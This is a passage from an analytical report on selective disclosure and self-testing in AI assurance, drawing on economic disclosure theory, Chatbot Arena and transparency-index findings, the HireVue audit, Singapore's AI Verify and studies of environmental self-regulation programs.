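The fourth condition is just as demanding. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying the case where the buyer cannot check how many pieces of data the salesman has, but did not explore it. That case includes a seller with an unknown number of saved test runs.

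He did solve a simpler problem, in which the buyer has time to consider only a few of the results. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A bank could use this as a rule of thumb, but only if it knows how many tests the seller ran. If a seller runs its model on ten sets of loan records and shows the bank two results, the bank should assume that the other eight were no better than the worse of those two.

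Grossman also considered cases where buyers cannot verify quality, such as how well a car is built. Buyers can see whether the car breaks down, so a good manufacturer can offer a warranty, and buyers should be wary of a manufacturer that offers only partial cover. The credit-model seller could likewise promise a refund if defaults among approved borrowers exceeded an agreed rate in the first year. This would probably be more convincing than another chart, but harder to write than a car warranty. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the seller's product, whereas defaults also depend on whom the bank lends to and on the state of the economy.

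### How people respond to silence in an experiment

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last condition in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. The other player, the receiver, then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more when the receiver guesses high.

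By the unraveling argument, every sender with a number above 1 should report it. In the experiment, senders disclosed favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones, so unraveling was only partial.

The researchers also asked players what they expected the others to do. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silent senders, in both their guesses and their stated beliefs. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average. Senders withheld information because they expected generous guesses, and those who expected more generous guesses withheld more.

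Suppose senders withhold only 1s and 2s, so the average withheld number is 1.5. A receiver who hears nothing and guesses 3, the average of all five numbers, is guessing twice that.

Receivers lacked skepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. A supermarket buyer who finds out every week which suppliers were hiding something might learn to be suspicious. A bank that buys a credit model every few years gets little practice, and a loan applicant gets even less. But a bank has professional risk managers whose job is to ask what is missing, so it may well do better than people playing an unfamiliar game.

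### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The best evidence of selective disclosure in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that scores chatbots by having visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

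To see how much a company could gain by choosing which score to publish, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but a company with that choice would publish 1069. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

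With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true level through luck alone. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so its best score probably reflected some real improvement. Trying 27 versions and selling the best one is ordinary product development, and customers benefit from any real improvement it produces. But if they see only the best score, they can't tell how much of it is luck. The version available to them may also differ from the one on the leaderboard, as Singh and colleagues point out with reference to Llama 4.

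Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize, and they began the study after suspecting that the site treated their models unfairly. Their simulations also seem unreliable. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten private versions in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. But the count of private versions and the experiment with identical copies don't depend on the simulations.

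The companies on Chatbot Arena could improve their scores by testing privately, even though they controlled neither the questions nor the voters. A company running AI Verify also chooses the test records, so it has more opportunity to improve its results this way.

A developer's score can also differ from an outsider's because the two ran different tests under the same name. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the set, tested the version released in April 2025 and measured about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. Both figures could be accurate, but a customer who expected the released model to score 25% would have been disappointed.

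### What AI developers disclose

If buyers reliably penalized AI developers for withholding information, developers would compete to disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

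The comparison with the previous year is rough, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the mix of companies was different. But some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Most of the developers publish evaluations, but outsiders often lack the code and prompts they would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how many of the questions a model had already seen. The bank has the same problem if its seller doesn't disclose whether the test loans came from the training records.

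Only seven companies submitted information for the index, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers scored six others from public sources, and the three lowest scorers were all in this group. That fits the idea that silence is a bad sign, although companies that submit information can also fill gaps and raise their scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, so the pressure to disclose seems to have worked only partly. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top.

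Public reporting of safety tests seems hardly to have begun for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty.

Developers had published capability benchmark results for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five. Staufer and colleagues see this as a weak form of "safety-washing", in which developers publicize principles and disclose the evidence selectively. They are probably partly right, but most of the developers published neither kind of result. A company with no published results may still have done testing, and sellers of business software may share results privately with customers. Since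 25 of the 30 products have no published internal safety results, a buyer can't infer much about any one of them from the lack of results.

### When a seller's reputation makes its report credible

Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to make the temptation to mislead as strong as possible. Most software companies, however, hope to keep their customers. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) and the literature that followed argue that the prospect of repeat business gives sellers a reason to behave well without any inspector. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarizes the argument that a seller that expects to charge more than its costs in the future will keep quality high to protect those profits.

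Suppose the seller could save $500,000 by leaving a flaw in its credit model and giving the bank a flattering report, and the bank's future business is worth $2 million to the seller. Misleading the bank pays only if the chance of getting caught and losing that business is below 25%. A seller that serves many banks has more to lose if the banks talk to one another, while a startup that expects to run out of money next year has much less to lose.

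Concern for reputation can restore much of a report's value even if it doesn't restrain every seller. If four in five sellers ran the fixed test once and reported the result, while the rest published the best of five runs, a good result would raise the bank's confidence to about 84%. The figure would be 87.5% if every seller reported a single run and 74% if every seller published the best of five.

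But the seller's reputation protects the bank only if the bank can find out whether the seller's claims were true. Within a year or two, the bank will know how many approved borrowers defaulted and can compare that figure with the seller's prediction, but it will not learn whether the people it declined would have repaid. So the seller's reputation gives the bank more reason to trust a claim about defaults than a claim that the model rarely rejects creditworthy women.

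Selective reporting is also easier to excuse than a lie. If the bank learns a year later that four earlier test runs went badly, the seller can reply that it never claimed to have run only one. The bank can weaken that excuse by asking, before it buys, for a signed statement of how many runs there were and the result of each. Leaving out a run would then make the statement false, which would harm the seller more if the bank found out and might, depending on the law, let the bank claim damages.

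Loan applicants have no comparable leverage over the seller because they are not its customers, and a woman the model wrongly rejects will probably never learn which company built it.

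## Does self-testing legitimize products more than it constrains them?

People who call self-testing "theater" usually claim that it leads customers, regulators or the public to trust a product more, and that it doesn't make the company behave correspondingly better. The charge depends on both claims, because a test that doesn't increase trust may waste time but misleads no one, and critics have little to complain about if the product improves as much as people's trust in it.

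Suppose banks correctly believe that 70 of every 100 credit models are sound. Sellers then start running AI Verify and advertising it, and banks come to believe that 85 of every 100 tested models are sound. The extra trust is deserved if sellers have fixed enough faults to make that true. If only 72 are sound, testing has raised banks' trust by 15 percentage points but the share of sound models by only two points.

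Banks could also be right to trust a tested model more even if no seller had fixed anything, but only if the results separated sound models from unsound ones. That is hard to achieve when sellers choose what to show.

### Why organizations might display more than they do

The best-known name for the problem comes from *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by Michael Power, a British professor of accounting. Auditing had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, universities and local government. Power argued that auditors often checked an organization's systems of control instead of the work itself, and that organizations learned to produce the records auditors wanted. Such an auditor would confirm that the credit-model seller has a written procedure for reviewing fairness, but wouldn't look for good borrowers the model had turned away. Most of AI Verify's process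 checks also call for documents.

Power was building on an older idea in sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not they help with the work. Following every procedure strictly would often get in the way, so organizations let their daily practice differ from the procedures they display. This gap is called decoupling. One sign of it is that organizations describe their goals as activities instead of results, as when hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's words, "treat, not cure, patients".

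They expected less of this where customers can judge the product for themselves. A bank can judge a credit model only in part, because it can check defaults but not wrongful rejections. The seller's fairness procedures could therefore become a formality more easily than its procedures for predicting defaults.

Meyer and Rowan also noticed that outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept credentials at face value, because inspection is disruptive and implies distrust. A bank manager who has already promised a new credit model to the board may not want to know what is behind each "Yes" on the checklist.

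None of this requires dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly commit to a procedure often work hard to make things turn out well, and they called the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". They took no position on whether organizations do more harm than good when their work departs from their formal procedures. Their theory gives a reason to look for a gap between a seller's checklist and its conduct, but it does not measure that gap.

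The American sociologist Lauren Edelman extended the argument to law. Her book *Working law* starts from the fact that American civil rights law is broad and ambiguous, which leaves managers to shape what it means in practice. Companies responded to the law with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Some of these had little effect, but lawyers and judges came to see them as signs that a company was obeying the law. Edelman called such measures symbolic compliance.

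*When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, provides evidence for the claim about judges. It examined a representative sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred from the existence of an employer's policies that it had not discriminated, without asking whether the policies worked. They were especially likely to do so when they had to judge something they couldn't observe directly, such as the employer's intent.

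Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win these cases when judges relied on such policies uncritically. The pattern was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to be more favorable to employees, so sympathy for business is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a judge who has already decided that the employer should win may cite its policies to support the decision, so part of the link may exist because the outcome shaped the reasoning.

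An AI Verify report could play the same part in a lawsuit. If a rejected applicant accused a bank of discrimination, the bank might produce a report with every fairness check marked "Yes", and a judge with no training in statistics could easily take it as a sign of good faith. Companies' own procedures may still have some value. A reply to Edelman, *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), accepts much of her theory but argues that letting managers interpret the law is not always harmful.

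### Audit washing and safety-washing

Critics of AI audits have made similar arguments since about 2020. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu warn that a company can use an inadequate audit to "claim credit without doing the work". They think this often happens through self-audits that lack clear standards. AI Verify has a published checklist and defined metrics, so it isn't the worst case they have in mind. But it lets the company decide how large a fairness gap is acceptable, which is the standard a rejected borrower would care about most.

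The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by requiring a company to get an outside assessment of its privacy program. Goodman and Tréhu cite one that Google submitted, which suggested perfect compliance although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period the assessment covered. They explain that such an assessment compares a company with its own goals, while an audit compares it with someone else's standards. A company with modest goals can therefore do very well in an assessment.

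Their longest example fits the charge of audit washing less well. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit after pressure from Congress and campaigners. In their 89-page final report, published in 2020, the auditors described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would adopt more of their proposals but not all of them. The audit could not force Facebook to change, so it was a weak constraint. But a weak constraint counts as audit washing only if the company also comes out looking better, and it is hard to see how a report that led to such terrible headlines legitimized anything.

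Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) make the charge most bluntly in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, writing that internal auditing is insufficient and "easily becomes safety-washing". In the preprint, Manheim and colleagues (2024) compare it with a business that refuses an outside audit of its accounts because it has already checked them itself. Investors would not accept this from a company seeking their money. Manheim and colleagues see advantages in internal audits and would prefer companies to have both internal and external ones. Their claim about safety-washing rests on analogy and earlier writing, so it doesn't establish how often internal audits go wrong.

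Manheim and colleagues also object to companies quietly fixing the faults an audit finds. They think auditors should report a failure even if the company corrects it before release, because otherwise nobody outside learns that the company built an unsafe system, and other companies can't learn from the fix. This conflicts with the argument that privacy encourages companies to look for faults. Privacy probably has both effects. A seller that quietly fixes its model helps its own applicants, but a rival with the same flaw still has to find it on its own.

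They are fairly relaxed about pass marks, and compare an AI audit with an audit of an insolvent company. The auditor's job is to report the insolvency, and others decide what to do about it. By that reasoning, AI Verify can be worthwhile without a pass mark, but only if someone reports the bad results.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, made a broader argument in 2023, warning that audits could entrench the industry's power. Companies including Microsoft, Google and IBM had built their own auditing tools and could influence what counts as a proper audit. Large companies can also treat complying with procedural rules as a routine business expense. Audits may also draw attention away from rules that ban certain uses of AI, and from the question of whether a system should exist at all.

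The AI Now Institute has some evidence that industry prefers voluntary frameworks to binding rules. At a 2022 congressional hearing, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce opposed "prescriptive regulation" as premature and endorsed voluntary frameworks like NIST's. A business lobby therefore used a voluntary framework to argue against binding rules, but the testimony doesn't show that lawmakers were persuaded or that they would otherwise have passed a law.

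### How HireVue advertised a narrow audit

HireVue, an American company that sells video interview software, is an unusually clear example of a company that used a narrow review to support broad advertising claims. The privacy group EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue judged applicants with a secret algorithm and falsely denied using facial recognition. In 2020, HireVue hired ORCAA, an auditing firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to check one of its products for unfairness.

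ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career job candidates. The software used recorded interviews and games to score candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview and the lowest-ranked were rejected. ORCAA stated that this was not a comprehensive audit. It left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales, and the case it examined was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

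ORCAA found that "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In a press release quoting this finding, HireVue (2021) changed "The assessments" to "[HireVue] assessments", which made a finding about one use of one product line read like a finding about everything the company sold. The release also called the case "a representative use case", which is close to the opposite of what ORCAA had written. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article from the human-resources trade body SHRM, repeated the claim that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised".

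HireVue did say in the next sentence that the audit covered an assessment for early-career candidates, and told readers where to get the report. The unusual case may even have been harder than average, since ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. But *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a paper from the American think tank Brookings, argues that the audit missed the types of model most likely to be biased, and that HireVue misrepresented the audit.

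The audit was also shallower than the word suggests. According to Brookings, ORCAA read HireVue's documents and talked to staff and outside groups, but didn't analyze the company's data or test its models. ORCAA acknowledged that it had taken HireVue's word for which fixes were complete. Brookings says an audit can lead to private introspection, public accountability or "theater for public relations", depending on choices like these.

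The audit seems to have constrained HireVue somewhat. About 5% of videos contained too little speech for the software to score, so HireVue passed them to human reviewers. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue started scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap. Whether this helped the candidates is less clear, because the ORCAA report doesn't give the scores they then received, and a candidate who says "I don't know" might well prefer a human reviewer.

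The change that attracted the most attention, HireVue's removal of facial analysis from its assessments, owed little to the audit because it had begun before ORCAA started work. Fortune's headline, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), could easily have led readers to think the audit was responsible.

HireVue went further than AI Verify requires by paying an outside firm and releasing a report. People could catch the altered quotation only because they could compare it with the original, even though Brookings says HireVue had put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. Finbots.ai, which sells credit models, released no AI Verify report that a skeptical bank could compare with its announcement.

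### How much of the charge fits AI Verify?

Hardly anyone seems to have accused AI Verify by name of legitimizing products more than it constrains them. An early critic in Vulcan Post, a news site covering Southeast Asian startups, asked how developers would ensure that the data they entered was accurate, and suggested using the toolkit to supplement existing guidelines. That is a fair worry about the inputs, but it is not an accusation of whitewashing. The World Privacy Forum's criticism is about whether the metrics are valid. Most of the case against AI Verify as assurance theater therefore comes from criticism of audits in general, and often of audits by outsiders.

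Evidence about AI Verify itself is stronger for the claim about trust than for the claim about conduct. The Ministry of Communications and Information announced the toolkit as a way for companies "to build trust with their stakeholders", and the AI Verify Foundation repeated the phrase almost word for word in its primer. Critics therefore don't have to uncover a hidden motive to show that raising trust is one of the toolkit's purposes, though there is nothing wrong with that aim if the products deserve the trust.

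Companies have used AI Verify's name to promote themselves, most clearly in finbots.ai's announcement and X0PA's claim to be certified. Some firms get a reputational benefit merely from joining the AI Verify Foundation. Avanade, a technology consultancy, told the Foundation that membership would "highlight our commitment" to responsible AI and help build trust and goodwill with its customers. Avanade wasn't claiming that its products had passed a test, but a customer who saw the Foundation's name on a vendor's website might assume that the vendor's products had.

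AI Now's worry about industry power also has some support here. IBM and Microsoft, whose fairness libraries the Toolkit includes, each got a vote on the Foundation's governing committee. If IMDA is still one of the nine premier members and the voting rule hasn't changed, companies now hold eight of the nine votes.

That is a lot of influence for companies whose products the Toolkit might test, but their interests differ. Resaro, one of the newer premier members, sells independent testing, so it would gain if customers thought self-testing was inadequate. A company that sells AI models might prefer a lenient checklist. IMDA owns the Foundation, which also limits what any of them can do.

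The Foundation's published decisions don't show who prevails. The 2025 checklist made things easier for companies by loosening the limit on how much a model's outputs may vary, but it also added checks. Because the committee's discussions are confidential by default, an outsider can't tell whether a company proposed the looser limit, or whether anyone proposed a pass mark and was overruled. The Foundation could easily address suspicion about company influence by publishing the minutes.

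Singapore preferred voluntary frameworks before AI Verify existed, so the toolkit can't have caused that preference. *AI as a digital asset*, an overview by the law firm Bird & Bird, contrasts Singapore's approach with the European Union's binding rules. The Future of Privacy Forum records that Singapore released the second edition of its voluntary governance framework, along with a self-assessment checklist, in 2020. The timing therefore doesn't support the simplest form of the most serious charge, which would be that AI Verify has helped Singapore avoid passing laws.

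AI Verify could still have helped Singapore's light regulation last. A government with a testing toolkit can more easily resist calls for legislation than one with only a list of principles. To show that this happened, critics would need to find an official who cited AI Verify as a reason not to legislate, or a proposed law that was dropped because of it. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the light regulation to Singapore's economic goals and small size, neither of which depends on the toolkit.

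Edelman's theory suggests that symbolic compliance matters most when a regulator or court accepts it as actual compliance. In banking, the Foundation already presents AI Verify as a way to meet the central bank's testing requirements. The toolkit could improve supervision if bank supervisors examine the figures and ask how the bank chose them. But if they only note that a report is on file, Singapore will have the problem that Edelman found in American courts.

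Singapore's defenders point out that the government has issued disclaimers that AI Verify doesn't guarantee safety, and that it awards no quality mark for companies to display. Both choices guard against overclaiming, and a government that wanted to whitewash products would probably have created a mark. But neither choice stopped X0PA from advertising a certification.

The best reply is that nobody has shown that buyers were misled. No bank appears to have complained that it bought a bad credit model because of an AI Verify report. Banks have risk managers, and any who read finbots.ai's announcement may have discounted it and asked for the figures. But a misled bank might never learn that the model had wrongly rejected applicants, so the absence of complaints is only modest evidence that AI Verify does no harm.

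### Do people trust a label whatever is behind it?

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) tested the claim about trust more directly, through interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 others chosen to match the Swiss population. Labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about how well the AI worked.

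That pattern should concern regulators because people facing a high-stakes decision, such as a loan, have the most to lose from a misleading label and were also the most influenced by labels. The three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes* likewise found that a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it. Much of the effect came through cognitive trust, which is people's judgment that a system is competent and reliable.

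But trusting a labeled product more can be reasonable if certified products are usually better than uncertified ones and people know nothing else about the product. To show that labels raise trust regardless of rigor, researchers would have to vary the rigor, for example by telling one group that an independent laboratory awarded the label after strict tests and another that the company had filled in its own checklist. If trust rose equally in both groups, critics would have a strong case.

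In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer showed participants imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, either with no label or with a traffic-light-style label that rated their trustworthiness from low to high. A graded label can at least warn people off a bad product, unlike an announcement that a company has "completed" AI Verify.

Consumers' reactions to an imaginary fridge after a few seconds are also a poor guide to how a bank's credit committee would decide, since the committee has weeks and can ask questions. The judges in Krieger and colleagues' study suggest that experts aren't immune, but nobody seems to have run an experiment on professional buyers with AI Verify reports. Meyer and Rowan proposed a similar experiment in 1977, to test whether banks would lend more to firms that attached econometric projections to their plans. A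 researcher today could give loan officers a description of a credit model, with or without the Foundation's 71-page sample report. The model in that report is right only half the time, so any officer who trusted it more with the report would be responding to something other than the results.

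## Do voluntary self-checks change what companies do?

AI Verify could improve products even if buyers read too much into its reports. The published accounts don't show whether it does, because they don't compare users with similar firms that never tried it. Suppose 20 sellers of credit models run the Toolkit, and 12 of them reduce their fairness gaps over the next year. AI Verify would have made no difference if 12 of 20 similar sellers without the Toolkit did the same, perhaps because training methods improved.

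Voluntary and mandatory AI policies are both so new that there is little evidence on how well either works, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

Environmental regulation has a much longer record. Large American factories must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and regulators record which plants break the law, so researchers can check whether companies that join a voluntary program do better than companies that don't. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) reviewed earlier studies, most of which found little connection between self-regulation and measurable improvement. Some programs did seem to work, and they differed from the failures in ways relevant to AI Verify.

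### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The industry's main trade association required every member to take part. Members adopted ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, and each year they sent the association a self-assessment signed by the chief executive.

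Much of this resembles AI Verify. The codes listed procedures a company should have but didn't limit how much it could pollute. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company might have satisfied it by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

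King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business. They then combined the plants' scores into one for each firm and checked whether members or non-members improved faster.

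Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. That gap is about a ninth of the usual variation in firms' yearly changes and is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Total emissions followed a similar pattern. After the program began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about two.

King and Lenox describe the evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members as weak, because the gap was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between firms. That test could use only firms that joined or left during the study, and there were few of those, since membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms. King and Lenox are more confident that the program did not make members improve faster.

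The study also found that companies with higher emissions were more likely to join. They had more to gain from membership, because after an accident they could cite it as proof that they had followed accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that the problem is hard to avoid because a company whose failure damages its whole industry's reputation suffers only part of the harm, so it has too little reason to prevent the failure.

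A more charitable explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions also fell by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care did some good, but its members got the credit for extra effort that came more from non-members.

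### Factories that reported their own violations

The EPA's Audit Policy requires more of companies than Responsible Care did, because a company has to admit that it broke the law before it gets any benefit. The policy reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them to the agency, and commit to keep policing themselves.

Toffel and Short argue that outsiders can learn something from a company's promise only if bad companies would find it too burdensome to make. They contrast the Audit Policy with WasteWise, a program in which the EPA told companies, "The amount of time and money you invest is up to you!" Another EPA program, Performance Track, gave participants marketing help regardless of their results. This help included motivational posters, flags and draft letters of congratulation for state governors to sign.

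AI Verify is closer to WasteWise than to the Audit Policy. A seller must spend some staff time on it, but doesn't have to tell a regulator if, for example, its credit model wrongly rejects young applicants.

In a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short found that factories that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but only if they already had clean records. In the published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they reported that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. This suggested that regulators had been right to shift their attention away from these companies.

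Short and Toffel also studied when companies keep such promises in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties, and less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law.

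A company that signs up only to escape a penalty may lose interest once it has escaped, which may explain the result about threats. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* draws the practical lesson that watching companies works better than warning them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

*Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections made companies more likely to come forward under the Audit Policy. It compared 551 companies that had used the policy with 551 that had not and whose violations the authorities had discovered. Both results could be right, because inspections may do little to persuade companies to come forward but still affect the behavior of those that do.

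That study also found that companies tended to use the policy more for paperwork violations, such as failing to file a required form, than for serious violations involving emissions or permits. Sellers may be similarly selective with AI Verify. A seller might readily tick "No" for a missing document but hesitate to record that its model treats Black applicants worse.

### A voluntary standard that seems to have worked

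The best-known favorable evidence concerns ISO 14001, an international standard for how organizations manage their environmental effects. A factory that wants a certificate must review its practices, assign responsibilities, and plan how to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard mainly covers procedures and doesn't require proof of lower pollution. But certified factories undergo yearly audits, and the standard's publisher strongly encourages companies to use outside auditors. Setup and an outside audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

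Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured how long each facility was in violation of clean air rules in 2000 and 2001, taking into account its record in 1995 and 1996. They estimated that certification reduced time in violation by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

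Most of that effect comes from a statistical adjustment. Certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time in violation and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The estimate is larger because the facilities that joined would probably have had worse records than average without the program. That seems plausible, since facilities with higher emissions and more inspections were more likely to join, and other statistical methods gave similar results. But the margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 52 days a year.

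Obeying the rules is also different from polluting less, because American clean air rules often specify equipment and record-keeping instead of an amount of pollution. *Covenants with weak swords*, which covers more than 3,000 facilities, provides some evidence on pollution itself. It found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did.

Potoski and Prakash suggest two reasons why the standard worked. Some companies break rules because they don't know what the rules require, and a good management system helps them find out. Others break rules deliberately, and outside audits make that harder. Regulators and plant managers repeatedly mentioned the audits in interviews, but the study didn't compare audited facilities with unaudited ones, so it can't show how much the audits contributed.

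The first explanation is encouraging for AI Verify, which could help a seller that had never thought to compare its model's error rates across age groups. AI Verify offers much less protection against a seller that knows the rates differ and would rather not fix the problem.

Even a certificate doesn't guarantee that a company follows the standard every day. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based partly on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected customers to impose. By that logic, a bank that asks a seller for the evidence behind a few "Yes" answers could improve the seller's conduct as well as learn about it.

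### Does AI Verify have what the successful programs had?

None of these studies assigned companies to programs at random, so they can't prove which feature made some programs succeed. But those programs had more outside scrutiny than Responsible Care did in the 1990s.

| Feature | Responsible Care, 1990–96 | ISO 14001 | EPA Audit Policy | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Members of the trade association, more often dirtier firms | Any facility willing to pay; those with middling records were most likely to join | Companies that admit a violation, more often large ones | Any company; there is no public list |
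| Outside surveillance | The program required none | Yearly audits, plus government inspections | Government inspections | The program requires none |
| Penalties for backsliding | Possible expulsion, which the association never used | Weak within the program, but regulators can punish violations | Regulators can punish new violations | None within the program |
| Visible outcomes | Public emissions figures | Public emissions figures and government compliance records | Government compliance records | Whatever the company chooses to show |

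AI Verify most resembles Responsible Care, but without the public data on outcomes. That data wasn't enough to make Responsible Care work, but it let researchers discover that the program wasn't working. Without similar data, outsiders would probably never know if AI Verify's users improved more slowly than other companies.

It is hard to tell which kinds of company AI Verify attracts. The early users included large firms with reputations to protect, which may already have been more careful than average. If so, the bank could reasonably think better of a seller for using AI Verify, even if the testing changed nothing. But a seller with a poor model could easily join too.

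The evidence is mixed on which companies improve most. Short and Toffel found that companies with poor records were less likely to keep their promises, which suggests that self-checks have the least effect on the sellers a bank should worry about most. ISO 14001 seemed to have a slightly smaller effect at facilities with perfect records than across the whole sample, but the difference was about one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

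Outside pressure on companies can come from a regulator instead of the program itself. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, whose assessments had more influence because a government regulator backed it. The institute twice revealed its findings to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute also dealt with fewer companies, and they faced less competition, so the regulator may not be the only reason for its influence.

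Singapore's banks are in a somewhat similar position because the central bank supervises them. A bank that tests its own credit model knows that a supervisor may ask about the results, while an outside company that sells the model may have no supervisor. If the findings on air pollution carry over, AI Verify should do more good at the bank than at the seller.

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that effective programs have a forum where members can discuss problems and write new rules. AI Verify has such a forum in its Foundation, which brings companies together and has revised the checklist since 2023.

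Programs can also become stricter over time. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security program included third-party verification. King and Lenox's findings therefore describe the program's early years. Singapore may be moving in the same direction now that the Foundation accredits outside testers, but companies can still use AI Verify without hiring one. An experiment with pollution auditors in India also showed that outside auditors can fail.

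### What AI companies did after promising the White House

The closest AI equivalent to these studies concerns voluntary commitments made to the White House rather than to Singapore's government. Fifteen companies made eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly what their models can and can't do.

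Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

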